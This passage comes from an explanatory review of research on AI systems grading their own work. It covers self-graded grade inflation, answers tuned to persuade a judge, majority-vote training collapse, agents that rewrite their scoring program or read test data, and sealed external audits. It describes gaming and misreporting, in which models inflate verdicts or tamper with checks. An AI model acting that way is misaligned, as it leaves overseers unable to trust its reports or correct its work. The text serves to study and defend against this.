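- In the self-graded condition, the model answered and graded itself in the same way, and its grade was the reward.

On summarisation, Llama's self-graded reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy was about 0.05. With an external reward, accuracy was about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, was about 0.92 when Llama's own grade was its reward and 0.55 when its grade was ignored.

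The model used the same prompts and the same grading step in both conditions, so honest error and standing bias could inflate its grades in either. A higher grade earned more only in the self-graded condition. The difference of 0.37 is therefore the effect of the incentive, and the other 0.55 was present without it. The experiment cannot separate honest error from bias within that 0.55, because the models never graded anyone else's summaries.

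Making the grade the reward also introduced a reward for high grades and removed the reward for good summaries. Inflation grows if grades rise or accuracy falls. If accuracy in the ignored-grade condition was also about 0.20, roughly 0.15 of the 0.37 came from worse summaries and the rest from higher grades.

Inflation was much smaller on clearer tasks, at about 0.20 for self-graded film reviews. When the grade did not affect the reward, inflation on film reviews and arithmetic was close to zero or negative. Africa and Ting suggest that honest work has a lower expected reward on a vague task, so the certain reward from a high grade becomes the better option sooner.

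Easy tasks also leave less room for inflation. A model that classifies 80 percent of reviews correctly can inflate its average grade by at most 0.20, even if it gives itself full marks every time. Low inflation on an easy task is therefore poor evidence that a model grades honestly.

Mistral still answered 75 percent of the arithmetic questions correctly while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting take this as a sign that capable models can treat good work and high grades as two sources of reward. But once the grade was the reward, a correct answer earned nothing in itself. Mistral may have kept its arithmetic ability because training did not penalize correct answers.

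Africa and Ting's summarisation figures also depend on ROUGE, which scores a summary by the words it shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score poorly, so a model that gives 0.7 to a summary whose ROUGE score is 0.2 is not necessarily overconfident. This makes the 0.55 hard to interpret but matters less for the difference between the conditions, which used the same measure. The experiment covers only two models of seven or eight billion parameters, and larger ones might resist the incentive or exploit it more subtly.

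### Answers that become more convincing

A model can also get its wrong answers accepted by making them more persuasive. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained newer Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems. A model wrote four answers to each question and judged them without seeing the correct answer. Training then made the answers it accepted more likely and those it rejected less likely.

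After two rounds of training in which its own verdicts set the reward, a four-billion-parameter model judged 94 percent of its answers correct, up from 72 percent, but its true accuracy stayed at about 20 percent. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the correct one, accuracy rose by 3 percentage points and the gap between the model's verdicts and its accuracy barely changed. Rewarding the model's own verdicts therefore caused the inflation.

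To test whether the judge had become more lenient, Zhou used the untrained model to judge answers from before and after training. It accepted 65 percent of the earlier wrong answers and 89 percent of the later ones. Since the judge was the same, the increase must have come from changes in the answers. Models from other families also accepted more of the later wrong answers, with Llama's rate rising from 48 to 57 percent and Gemma's from 76 to 92 percent.

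To leave plenty of room for inflation, Zhou had kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning before it answered. When models could reason normally, their accuracy started between 76 and 88 percent, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. The result also varied between runs. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma as both writer and judge, three of the five runs showed inflation.

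The judge could have caught most of the errors. When Zhou told it to work out the problem itself while checking an answer, it still accepted 72 percent of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted 1.2 percent. The judge could see the proposed answer both times, but in the first case that answer seems to have steered its calculation. This remedy needs a judge that can solve the problem. On programming tasks, a smaller judge whose own solutions were mostly wrong did slightly worse when it wrote its own answer first.

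Training can also turn an honest error into a habit. In *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 to cook meals in a text-based game. The reward combined the game's score with the model's own judgment of whether each action had been useful. The model overrated checking what it was carrying, which it judged useful 81 percent of the time. These checks rose from 8.5 percent of its actions before training to 24.3 percent afterwards.

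Yao and colleagues then added a reward for accurate self-judgment. The reward was largest when the share of actions the model called useful was within 0.1 of the share of the available game score it obtained, and smallest when the two differed by 0.6 or more. Checks fell to 14.3 percent of the model's actions, and its success rate on new games rose from 25.6 to 28.9 percent. Even the uncorrected judgments had been slightly better than none, since training on the game's score alone gave a success rate of 24.5 percent.

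### What a fresh context can repair

Starting a new conversation removes the record of the model doing the work, so it should help when the model can recognise bad work but judges it less well after producing it. GPT-5 showed this pattern in Khullar and colleagues' experiment, where its ratings in a fresh context separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly.

The benefit in ordinary use is less certain. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in code, documents and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then asked the model to find them. The model found 27 percent of the errors when it reviewed the work in a fresh session, and 28 percent in a single review in the original session. The fresh review raised fewer false alarms, but its lead on a score combining both measures could have been chance. It clearly beat a second review in the original session. The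 evidence is weak, partly because Song excluded one set of reviews whose records could not be confirmed as genuine. Planted errors also differ from mistakes the model made itself and failed to notice.

A fresh context cannot give a reviewer an ability it lacks. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers worked in separate sessions, and their AUROC was still between 0.51 and 0.58. The tasks help explain the gap between these scores and GPT-5's 0.99. Kaddour and colleagues chose repairs that typically involved about a hundred lines of code across four files, while Khullar and colleagues gave the model the relevant files and asked for a single patch.

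If a model has learned in training to give itself full marks, starting a new conversation doesn't undo that, because every conversation runs the same trained model. To remove the incentive, the developer has to stop using the model's own grade as the reward. Africa and Ting's results suggest that considerable overconfidence can remain even then.

Work can also contain inflated claims about its own quality, which can sway a judge even in a new context. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that learned during training to state that its answers met the marking criteria even when they lacked the required explanation, and reports that a separate judge could still give these answers high scores. The researchers regraded the answers with instructions to ignore such claims and look for text that actually met each criterion.

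## When optimization pressure makes exploitation likely

A judge that wrongly passes one failure in five does limited harm if the agent consults it once. The harm grows with optimization pressure, which is how strongly training, selection or repeated attempts favour whatever scores highest. An agent can retry a task until an attempt passes, and a developer can generate many candidates and keep the one with the highest grade. Training can adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it produces high-scoring work more often. Unlike retrying and selection, this changes the model itself and so affects everything it does afterwards.

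### Retrying until an attempt passes

Suppose a maintainer gives a coding agent a difficult repair and lets it judge its own work. Each attempt has a 10 percent chance of succeeding. The agent passes 95 percent of its successes and 20 percent of its failures. An attempt therefore has a 9.5 percent chance (0.1 × 0.95) of ending in a real completion and an 18 percent chance (0.9 × 0.2) of ending in a false one. Otherwise, the agent reports that it has not finished.

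Now suppose the agent may try up to ten times and stops at the first pass. If the attempts and verdicts are independent, the chance that no attempt passes is 0.725¹⁰, or about 4 percent. The remaining 96 percent divides between false and real completions in the same ratio as before, 18 to 9.5.

| Attempts allowed | Real completion | False completion | No pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 9.5% | 18% | 72.5% |
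| **3** | 21% | 41% | 38% |
| **10** | 33% | 63% | 4% |

The agent judges every attempt the same way and never intends to cheat. About 65 percent of its passes are false whether it has one attempt or ten. But the extra attempts make it much more likely to end with a pass, and therefore more likely to end with a false one.

With a stricter judge, retrying is worthwhile. If the agent passed only 2 percent of its failures, ten attempts would end in a real completion 59 percent of the time and a false pass 11 percent of the time. The results also depend on whether the attempts are independent. An agent that repeats the same mistake and rejects it each time gains nothing from retrying. If it instead edits whatever the judge objected to, it may get a false pass sooner.

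Selection can bring out exploits that are too rare to notice in ordinary use. Suppose one candidate in 200 contains a sentence that gets full marks without solving the task, and all other candidates score lower. If a developer keeps the top-graded of n candidates, the chosen candidate contains the exploit with probability 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is 5 percent for 10 candidates, 39 percent for 100 and 99 percent for 1,000.

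### Rewarding the most common answer

Majority voting is the setup in which researchers have studied the effect of training most closely. The model answers each question several times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The model's own answers therefore determine which ones count as correct, even though it never writes a grade.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, derive what this reward does to a single question. Let p be the probability of the leading answer before an update and p′ its probability afterwards. The leading answer earns 1 and the others nothing, so the expected reward after the update is p′. Training also pays a cost for moving away from the old probabilities, so the update maximises

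p′ − β[p′ ln(p′/p) + (1 − p′) ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p))].

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The number β sets the cost of moving. Setting the derivative with respect to p′ to zero gives

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/β.

Each update therefore multiplies the odds of the leading answer by e^(1/β), and solving for p′ gives

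p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, a leading answer that starts at 0.40 rises to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93 over three full steps. The formula has no term for the correct answer, so these numbers are the same whether the leading answer is right or wrong.

Real updates move a model only part of the way to the policy the theory describes. Most of He and colleagues' runs also had no KL penalty, so β, the penalty's weight in the theory, was not a setting in those runs. To test the theory's prediction, they trained a model on one mathematics problem at a time, using 1,024 answers per vote. On four problems, the most common answer started with 7 to 15 percent of the samples. It stayed in the lead throughout and had 98.5 to 99.8 percent after 50 steps.

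This process alone would not make a model useless. Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 60 questions out of 100, but its individual answers are right only 45 percent of the time. If the model came to always give its most common answer to each question, accuracy would rise to 60 percent. For accuracy to fall close to zero, training on some questions has to change the model's most common answers to other questions.

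### From early gains to collapse

He et al. trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, on three sets of competition problems, it matched or beat a copy trained with the correct answers. Then its accuracy fell while its voting reward kept rising.

Researchers tried to prevent collapse by tuning four training settings for each of five rewards based on the model's own outputs, but nearly every run eventually got worse. Even with the most stable settings, training still collapsed at about 1,000 steps, after roughly four passes through the problems.

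Stronger pressure made the collapse happen sooner. With 32 answers per vote, the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 answers, within 220. With eight or fewer, it stayed stable for a full pass through the problems. A larger vote identifies the leading answer more reliably, but the model also converges on that answer faster. A larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, became unstable sooner than the 1.7-billion-parameter one.

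The form of the collapse depended on the reward. A reward for giving an answer high probability made the model's answers very short, because every extra word lowers the probability of the whole answer. Rewards for the model's average certainty about each word made it repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using a majority vote over 32 answers as the reward. When they trained it on a set of difficult problems, accuracy on separate tests peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then fell sharply just as the voting reward jumped. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question.

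Giving the same answer to every question earns the maximum reward, because 32 identical answers always agree. It may also be easier to learn than a separate answer to each of 17,000 questions. This behaviour does not match the theorem by He and colleagues, in which each question keeps its original leading answer, because a single answer cannot have been the original leader on most questions.

Whether training collapses depends heavily on the number of problems. He and colleagues found no collapse within 600 steps when they trained on 32 or 128 problems, but training on 512 or more consistently collapsed. When they trained on 32 problems for which almost all of the model's initial votes were wrong, the model settled on wrong answers to those problems but still improved on other competition problems. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise a few answers through small, local changes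 to its weights, whereas thousands of problems force changes that affect the whole model.

Shafayat and colleagues saw similar stability when they trained on a test of only 30 problems. The model soon gave the same answer every time it tried a given problem. None of its answers then scored above the average for that problem, so training had no answer to reinforce.

### When wrong votes still help

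The early gains need explaining too, because a vote among a model's own answers adds no information about which answer is correct. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute the gains to how training combines many questions in one update. At ordinary batch sizes, more than 99 percent of the change in the model's output on a question comes from the other questions, so a wrong vote has little effect on its own question.

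In one batch, the vote was wrong on 76 questions. Wilson and colleagues estimated that the combined update would still raise the model's chance of a correct answer on 82 percent of them.

Wrong votes do more damage when their errors push the model in the same direction. A hundred errors of equal size add up to a hundred times one error if they share a direction, but only about ten times one error if their directions are unrelated, because they mostly cancel. The useful part of the update has a common direction, so in a large batch it outgrows unrelated errors.

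Random marking errors show this clearly. Suppose each answer's true mark r, which is 0 or 1, has a probability ε of being reversed. Its average mark is then

(1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r) = ε + (1 − 2ε)r.

Training subtracts the average mark for the question, which removes the constant ε, the share of marks that are wrong at random, and leaves the correct update multiplied by 1 − 2ε. If 30 percent of marks are wrong, the average update is 40 percent of its proper size but still points in the right direction. Wilson and colleagues confirmed that random errors at this rate did not change the direction. The direction did become wrong when they reversed the same share of marks by a rule, failing the longest correct answers and passing the shortest wrong ones.

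In five models, Wilson and colleagues could not distinguish the average direction of an update based on majority votes from that of an update based on correct answers. The same was true later in a training run, but this result only concerns single updates. By the end of training, a model trained with correct answers still did better on new problems than one trained with majority votes. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail when a model has the same misconception about many questions, or when training repeats the same questions until the model's errors on them add up.

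Their account fits the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw, because a habit of giving one answer to everything is an error shared across questions. But they compared the errors with random noise at steps 10 and 20, long before the other runs collapsed. Their warning about repeated questions also seems to conflict with the stable runs on 32 problems, where the model saw each problem 600 times. Both can be right, because errors did build up on those 32 problems but didn't spread to others.

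Chance can also decide which answer a question settles on. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, studied questions on which two answers start close together. Let g be the logarithm of the ratio between their starting probabilities. In the simplest case, where each answer's probability can change separately, the runner-up wins with probability

P(Z > g/s),

where Z is a standard normal variable and s measures the randomness that sampling adds to the votes. If g is half of s, the runner-up wins 31 percent of the time. If g is twice s, it wins 2.3 percent of the time. Because s grows with the square root of the step size, making the steps four times larger would raise that 2.3 percent to 16.

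In a real model, an update to one answer also changes the probabilities of others, which can favour one of the two leaders. Hwang and colleagues measured these side effects before training and used them to predict the winners on multiple-choice questions. Their predictions were better than those of a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards. In runs that continued for 300 steps, one answer reached a probability of 95 percent on 1,792 questions, and no other answer later overtook it on any of them. A correct answer that loses early is therefore unlikely to recover unless something other than the vote supports it.

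### Conditions for exploitation

The calculation for majority voting also applies to exploits in general. Suppose an agent can work honestly, for an average reward h, or use an exploit, for an average reward x. Each full update multiplies the odds that it uses the exploit by e^((x − h)/β). After k updates,

odds of exploit = starting odds × e^(k(x − h)/β).

This assumes that h and x stay fixed, but it shows what has to be true for an exploit to take over:

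- **The grade earns something.** If the agent's verdict affects neither its reward nor anything else it benefits from, inflating the verdict does not raise x.
- **Exploration can reach the exploit.** If the starting odds are zero, they stay at zero.
- **Honest success is harder.** The exploit spreads only if x is greater than h.
- **The pressure lasts.** A small advantage needs many updates, or large ones.
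- **No outside signal corrects it.** Checks that catch the exploit reduce x.

Suppose an agent uses an exploit on one attempt in 1,000, the exploit earns 1, honest work earns 0.2, and β is 1. The exploit becomes more common than honest work after nine full updates. If honest work earned 0.9, that would take 70 updates. Real updates are much smaller, so only the comparison between nine and 70 matters.

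For an exploit that occurs on one attempt in a million, the formula gives 18 updates, only twice as many as for one in 1,000. But training can strengthen only what the agent does, and in 10,000 attempts there is a 1 percent chance that such a rare exploit appears at all. Rarity doesn't offer this protection when an agent grades itself, because it writes a grade on every attempt.

How hard it is for a model to do a task honestly depends on what it has already learned. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that majority voting brought lasting gains only to models that had received extra training in mathematics. The general model Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions, then collapsed after 500 steps. Rewarding models for their own certainty led to collapse in every setting.

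Majority voting improved a three-billion-parameter Llama model that had first been trained on worked solutions that included the reasoning. It brought no substantial gain when the model had been trained on only the final solutions to the same problems. This comparison is stronger evidence than the difference between model families, because the starting model and the problems were the same.

Easier questions have a similar effect. When Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of their difficult problems, the model completed three passes through them without collapsing and performed about as well as a model trained on the full set with correct answers. They could pick the easy problems without knowing the answers, by keeping those on which the model's own answers agreed most often.

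Outside correction has to reach the errors that most affect training. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used correct answers to remove every question on which the vote was wrong, and training became stable. When correct answers were limited, supplying them for randomly chosen questions did not prevent collapse, but supplying them for the questions where they would change the update most worked much better. Wang and colleagues built a system to predict those questions. With correct answers for 20 percent of the samples, training with this system came much closer to the results of training with correct answers for every sample.

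Light checking can fail to make exploits less rewarding than honest work. If an exploit earns 1 when it goes undetected and nothing when it is caught, and checks catch a share c of exploits, it earns 1 − c on average. When honest work earns 0.2, the exploit earns more unless checks catch at least 80 percent of exploits.

Fixing the verdicts in advance can help even without new information. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote on every question before training and used those answers as the marking key throughout. Training became much more stable and reached a similar accuracy. The model could no longer earn reward by giving the same answer to every question, because the key did not change to match it. But fixed verdicts are not always enough. In a deliberately extreme experiment, He and colleagues updated a model 1,024 times using answers it had written before the first update.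 Its voting reward reached the maximum, while its accuracy on all three tests fell to zero.

### Puzzles that are easy to check

He and colleagues also describe a model that judged its own work and kept improving. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, one solution is (3 × 7) + 5. Finding a solution may require a search, but checking one takes a single calculation.

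Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base were trained on 4,000 puzzles and tested on another 1,000. Each model wrote an expression, then checked it under a separate prompt and answered "true" or "false". The share of correct solutions kept rising, and both models did much better than when they were trained to be confident.

The model's own verdict almost certainly set the reward, while a program with access to the right result measured real success. The paper is unclear about this, and one sentence can be read as meaning that the program computed the reward by scoring the expressions. But He and colleagues elsewhere call the model's verdict the reward used during training, and they list training with the true score as a separate comparison. They also found that agreement between the reward and the truth dropped at around step 200, then recovered and settled above 0.5. If the program had supplied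 the reward, the two would always have agreed.

He and colleagues attribute the temporary drop to the model trying to exploit its checker. They class this kind of reward as external because whether an expression equals the target does not depend on what the model believes. But the same model did the checking, so the verdict came from the agent itself.

The result counts against the claim that self-grading always leads to collapse. Easy checking keeps x low because the model can recognise most wrong expressions, and training raises h as the model learns to solve the puzzles. The checker still has to be competent. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model improved only with the more detailed of two checking prompts, which also told it not to look for its own solution. A version already trained to follow instructions improved with both prompts, from above 60 percent to above 80 percent.

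The description does not specify whether the copy that judged the expressions changed as the model trained. If it stayed fixed, the model could earn more reward only by writing expressions that the judge would accept, not by learning to answer "true" more often. Africa and Ting trained the model that wrote the grade and rewarded it for that grade, which is a harder test of honesty.

### Why a similar reward stayed stable

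Pu and colleagues found another exception besides Countdown. They rewarded a solver for agreeing with its other answers, and it stayed accurate as long as a strict gate kept out programs with inconsistent outputs. They conclude that the gate is enough to keep training stable.

The gate cannot be the whole explanation. He, Shafayat and their colleagues used mathematics problems that were already well-posed, each with a single correct answer, and training still collapsed. The choice of model does not explain the difference either, because Pu and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Base, which became unstable under majority voting in He and colleagues' experiments.

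Several other differences could have contributed:

- Pu and colleagues trained for at most 700 steps. He and colleagues' most stable run lasted about 1,000 before it collapsed, so a later failure remains possible. Shafayat and colleagues' model, however, was already declining by step 600.
- Pu and colleagues used a KL penalty of 0.01 to keep the model close to its starting point. He and colleagues found that a penalty of 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps, and Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed with a penalty of 0.001. A stronger penalty might do more.
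- Late in training, hardly any new programs entered the training data, so the solver mostly practised on old ones. Small, repeated sets of mathematics problems were stable too, though the store of old programs may have been much larger than 128.
- The system favoured programs that suited the solver's ability, much as Shafayat and colleagues did when they kept only the easiest problems.

The same model also had to write programs, where repeating one answer earns nothing, and this may have kept it from settling into that habit. No experiment has separated these explanations. A direct test would be to run the gated system for several thousand steps with a steady supply of new programs and no KL penalty. If it stayed stable, Pu and colleagues' explanation would be much stronger.

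### Exploitation without a desire for reward

The collapse under majority voting fits the argument in Turner's 2022 essay that reward can strengthen a behaviour without making the agent seek reward. The formula for p′ doesn't require the model to know about the vote. The model gives an answer slightly more often because that answer earned reward, the vote then favours it more strongly, and eventually the model gives only that answer. So even if Turner is right, a self-graded agent can still learn exploits that it finds by chance.

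The difference between a habit and a desire for reward matters more after training. If a developer began to reward something else, a model with a habit of repeating one answer would probably keep repeating it, while a model that sought reward would switch as soon as it learned of the change. Accuracy and reward curves cannot distinguish the two models, because both look the same while the old reward is in force. Højmark and colleagues' method of giving copies of a model different beliefs about its grader is better suited to telling them apart.

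### The limit on imperfect rewards

Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can choose freely among all policies, including those that act at random, two reward functions leave no room for hacking only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. A designer therefore cannot find an implemented reward that is imperfect but safe however hard the agent optimizes it.

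A reward that ranks individual tasks correctly can still be exploited if the agent can choose among them at random. Suppose three tasks are worth 2, 0.9 and 0 to the maintainer, and the implemented reward for them is 2, 1 and 0, so the reward ranks them correctly. The agent could choose the best task 48 percent of the time and the worthless one otherwise, for an average reward and an average value of 0.96. Switching from this mixture to always choosing the middle task would raise the reward to 1 but lower the value to 0.9.

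A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two rewards use weights that rank policies differently, some small change in those frequencies raises one total and lowers the other.

If the agent has only a finite list of policies, there is a useful but imperfect reward that never conflicts with the true one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the necessary condition that the policies must not all lie along a single line. Suppose they differ only in how often the agent chooses task A over task C. Any reward must then rank them from least A to most A, in the reverse order, or all equally, so no useful reward can be imperfect without conflicting with the true one.

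The definition of hackability does not cover how likely the bad change is or how much is lost when it happens. In the example with three tasks, the maintainer loses only 0.06. The definition also counts a constant reward as unhackable, because no change can raise it. An agent whose goal is satisfied in every state receives a constant reward, so a pair of rewards can count as unhackable even when the agent has no reason to do anything useful.

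Skalse and colleagues leave open when a hackable reward is safe under limited optimization. Shafayat and colleagues offer one practical answer. They set aside 1 percent of their difficult problems, with correct answers, and used accuracy on these to decide when to stop training. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same step as accuracy on the held-out problems, so stopping there kept most of the gains from majority voting and avoided the collapse.

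## What changes when an external checker holds the criterion

Shafayat and colleagues used held-out problems to decide when to stop training. These problems were useful because the model could neither choose nor grade them. An external checker applies the same idea to every attempt, with a person, program or other system outside the agent's control holding the criterion and giving the verdict. How much this helps depends on how much of the grading the agent no longer controls.

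### What has to leave the agent's hands

If a maintainer tells a coding agent only to "improve this program", the agent can write its own tests, run them and report success. For the check to be external, the maintainer has to set the criterion, gather the evidence, give the verdict and provide the feedback.

The maintainer needs to settle the criterion before the agent starts. Otherwise the agent can write tests that the existing program already passes, or delete a test that its new version fails. It can also produce something first and then name that as the goal.

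The checker has to gather its own evidence too. Even if the maintainer writes excellent tests, an agent that runs them and summarises the output can leave out failures or invent results. If the maintainer's own server runs the tests, the verdict doesn't depend on the agent's summary.

When an external checker grades the work, the agent can't just give itself full marks for any answer. This also removes any leniency in how a model grades work it has just done.

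It is easier to overlook how much the feedback reveals. Suppose the maintainer checks the shop's search page against forty hidden searches and tells the agent which ones failed. Each attempt reveals up to forty yes-or-no facts, and with enough attempts the agent can patch the page for those forty searches without fixing it for any others. If the maintainer returns only "accepted" or "rejected", each attempt reveals at most one such fact.

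If an external checker takes over only some parts of the grading, the agent can still game the rest. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) showed this in *RewardHackingAgents* with agents that edit machine-learning code. The agent's workspace held both the program that computed its score and the test data. A scripted attacker rewrote the scoring program and also made the training code read the test data. With no protection, both attacks succeeded in every run. Scoring the work with a clean copy of the program kept outside the workspace stopped only the rewriting, and blocking access to the test data stopped only the reading. Using both defences together stopped both attacks.

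Atinafu and Cohen also asked two small models simply to improve the score. Each model edited the scoring program in exactly 50 percent of its runs and never read the test data. That figure combines two agent designs, so one design may have edited the program every time and the other never. It is therefore weak evidence of how often agents tamper in general. Scoring outside the workspace lengthened the median run by 25 to 31 percent.

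### Programs that pass their own tests

*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that rewrite both a program and the tests used to judge it. Each agent started with a set of tests and a weak program for playing an Atari game. In each of ten rounds, a language model read the program, the tests and their results, then submitted new versions of the program and tests. The researchers did not train the model, so any improvement had to come from the code.

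Seven models each worked on five games: Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers then ran each final program through 30 episodes of its game and averaged the scores, an evaluation the agents never saw.

All 35 pairs of model and game ended with a self-score of at least 0.70 out of 1. GPT-5.5 finished with a self-score of 1.00 on every game. But its Breakout program averaged 7.4 points, compared with 30.5 for a human player, and its Seaquest program scored zero. In 15 of the 35 pairs, the final program did worse than random play.

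That count makes some of the failures sound worse than they were. Six of the 15 are Pong programs that scored −21, the lowest possible result, but random play scores −20.7. Others fell much further below random play, such as Kimi-K2.5's Space Invaders program, which scored 70 against a random score of 148.

Some agents never found a useful program, and others found one and then overwrote it. In one unprotected Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while its program kept passing nearly all of its tests.

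Part of the gap between self-scores and real scores arose because the agents did not know how their programs would be evaluated. The hidden evaluation changed how the games behaved, for example by sometimes repeating the previous button press regardless of what the program chose. Even an honest agent that tested its program thoroughly on the ordinary game would have overrated it. The agents also had little reason to game their tests, since a high self-score brought them no training reward. The experiment therefore shows that scores on self-written tests can diverge from real performance even without an incentive to inflate them, but it does not measure how much worse the gap would become if the self-score were the reward.

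### A sealed audit

Guo and colleagues then added an outside check, which they call a Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop. It lets the agent keep writing tests but takes away their power to decide which program survives. Each round works as follows:

1. The agent submits a new program and new tests, and the system checks that they are valid.
2. The agent's tests score the new program. The researchers record this self-score, but it does not affect the decision.
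3. The system plays both the current program and the new one on hidden instances of the game. Call their average scores b and c.
4. The system accepts the new program if c ≥ b − δ, where δ is a small allowance for chance.
5. After an acceptance, the new program and tests replace the old ones. After a rejection, the old program and tests both stay.
6. The agent learns only whether the system accepted its submission.

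The allowance δ is the larger of a fixed minimum and a set fraction of b. Suppose the minimum is 1 point and the fraction is one-tenth. If the current program scores 20, δ is 2, and the system accepts any new program that scores at least 18.

The hidden instances differ from those in the final evaluation, so the agent cannot do well in that evaluation just by fitting its program to the audit. But the rule can miss a gradual decline, because each accepted program becomes the new standard. If the score fell by a tenth every round, it could drop from 20 to about 7 in ten rounds without a single rejection.

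To find out which features of the audit matter, Guo and colleagues compared it with five alternatives:

- no protection;
- a rule that the agent may only make its tests stricter;
- a rule that the new program must beat a trivial one;
- a gate that uses the agent's own tests and keeps the old version after a rejection;
- the same audit, but with its scores revealed to the agent.

The two simple rules did not help. Under each, four of the six models in this comparison ended with lower Breakout scores than with no protection. An agent can satisfy the first rule by adding strict tests of situations that rarely arise. It can satisfy the second while losing skills its current program has, because a trivial program is easy to beat.

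The table shows the average Breakout scores for the other conditions. Each average covers three runs, and the number after ± is half the difference between the best and worst scores.

| Model | No protection | Self-test gate | Sealed audit | Audit with scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V4-Flash** | 9.0 ± 5.2 | 6.8 ± 2.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 | 14.4 ± 4.2 |
| **Gemini-3-Flash** | 7.9 ± 0.8 | 13.4 ± 5.8 | 30.0 ± 9.7 | 28.0 ± 1.4 |
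| **MiniMax-M2.7** | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 12.8 ± 9.4 | 13.5 ± 8.9 | 11.4 ± 10.1 |
| **Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro** | 19.1 ± 17.9 | 7.6 ± 3.4 | 35.1 ± 26.0 | 12.7 ± 7.7 |
| **Kimi-K2.5** | 5.4 ± 2.2 | Ran out of time | 20.9 ± 9.6 | 17.5 ± 6.1 |
| **GPT-5.5** | 7.4 ± 3.9 | 7.2 ± 0.2 | 15.2 ± 7.6 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |

All six models did better with the sealed audit than with no protection. Revealing the scores lowered the average for five models and left it unchanged for one. If secrecy made no difference, all five would favour the sealed audit about one time in 32, so secrecy probably does help.

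The size of the difference is much less certain. Across the six models, the sealed audit averaged 21.5 and the revealed audit 15.4, a difference of about 6 points. About 60 percent of that difference comes from Doubao, whose three sealed runs were spread over 52 points. Without Doubao, the difference shrinks to about 3 points.

### How much the outside evidence adds

The audit brings in outside evidence and also keeps the old program when the new one looks worse. Guo and colleagues separated these two effects in a smaller Breakout experiment that gave every condition the same number of attempts. Four models averaged 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 with the self-test gate and 15.4 with the sealed audit.

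About four-fifths of the improvement came with a gate that used only the agent's own tests. All three conditions reached similar peaks, but the unprotected agents lost an average of 6.9 points between their best program and their last. Agents with the self-test gate lost 0.5 points, and those with the audit lost 0.4. Much of the benefit seems to come from keeping good programs.

This comparison is also uncertain. GPT-5.5 averaged 19.9 with the self-test gate here but 7.2 with it in the main experiment, and DeepSeek's scores differed almost as much. The scores vary too much to show how much of the audit's advantage comes from outside evidence. The audit may also have helped because it could test programs under conditions the agent did not know about.

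On three other games, the audit did better than no protection in nine of twelve comparisons, tied in two and did slightly worse in one. The gains were sometimes large, as when DeepSeek's Ms. Pac-Man score rose from 204 to 1,092.

The audit can still be wrong. In a longer DeepSeek run on Breakout, it accepted a program whose audit score had risen from 12.7 to 14.2 but whose final evaluation score had fallen from 17.6 to 13.8. Repeated attempts make such errors more likely, and each wrongly accepted program becomes the standard for the next round.

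### How much the agent's own evidence can reveal

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit for any gate that relies only on evidence the agent can see. Let α be the chance that the gate rejects a new program that is no worse than the current one. Let β be the chance that it accepts one that is worse. P₊ gives the probability of each possible set of evidence when the new program is no worse, and P₋ gives the same when it is worse. Then

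α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P₊ and P₋ assign to the same event. It is 0 if good and bad programs produce evidence that looks the same, and 1 if their evidence never overlaps.

The proof takes one step. Let E be all the evidence on which the gate would accept. A good program fails to produce such evidence with probability α = 1 − P₊(E), and a bad one produces it with probability β = P₋(E). Adding these gives

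α + β = 1 − [P₊(E) − P₋(E)],

and the difference in square brackets cannot be larger than TV.

Suppose good programs pass all of the agent's tests 95 percent of the time, bad ones pass them all 75 percent of the time, and there is no other evidence. TV is then 0.2, so the two error rates add up to at least 0.8, and at least one is 0.4 or higher. A gate that accepts every passing program rejects 5 percent of the good ones and accepts 75 percent of the bad ones. A stricter gate could accept fewer bad programs, but it would reject more good ones.

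An agent that writes its own tests can also reduce TV. If it removes every test that its program might fail, good and bad programs alike always pass, TV falls to 0, and no gate can do better than guessing.

An independent reviewer who saw only the agent's test results could not keep both error rates below 0.4 either, however honest the reviewer was. Having an outsider give the verdict, without giving them more evidence, therefore removes bias but does not fix the lack of information.

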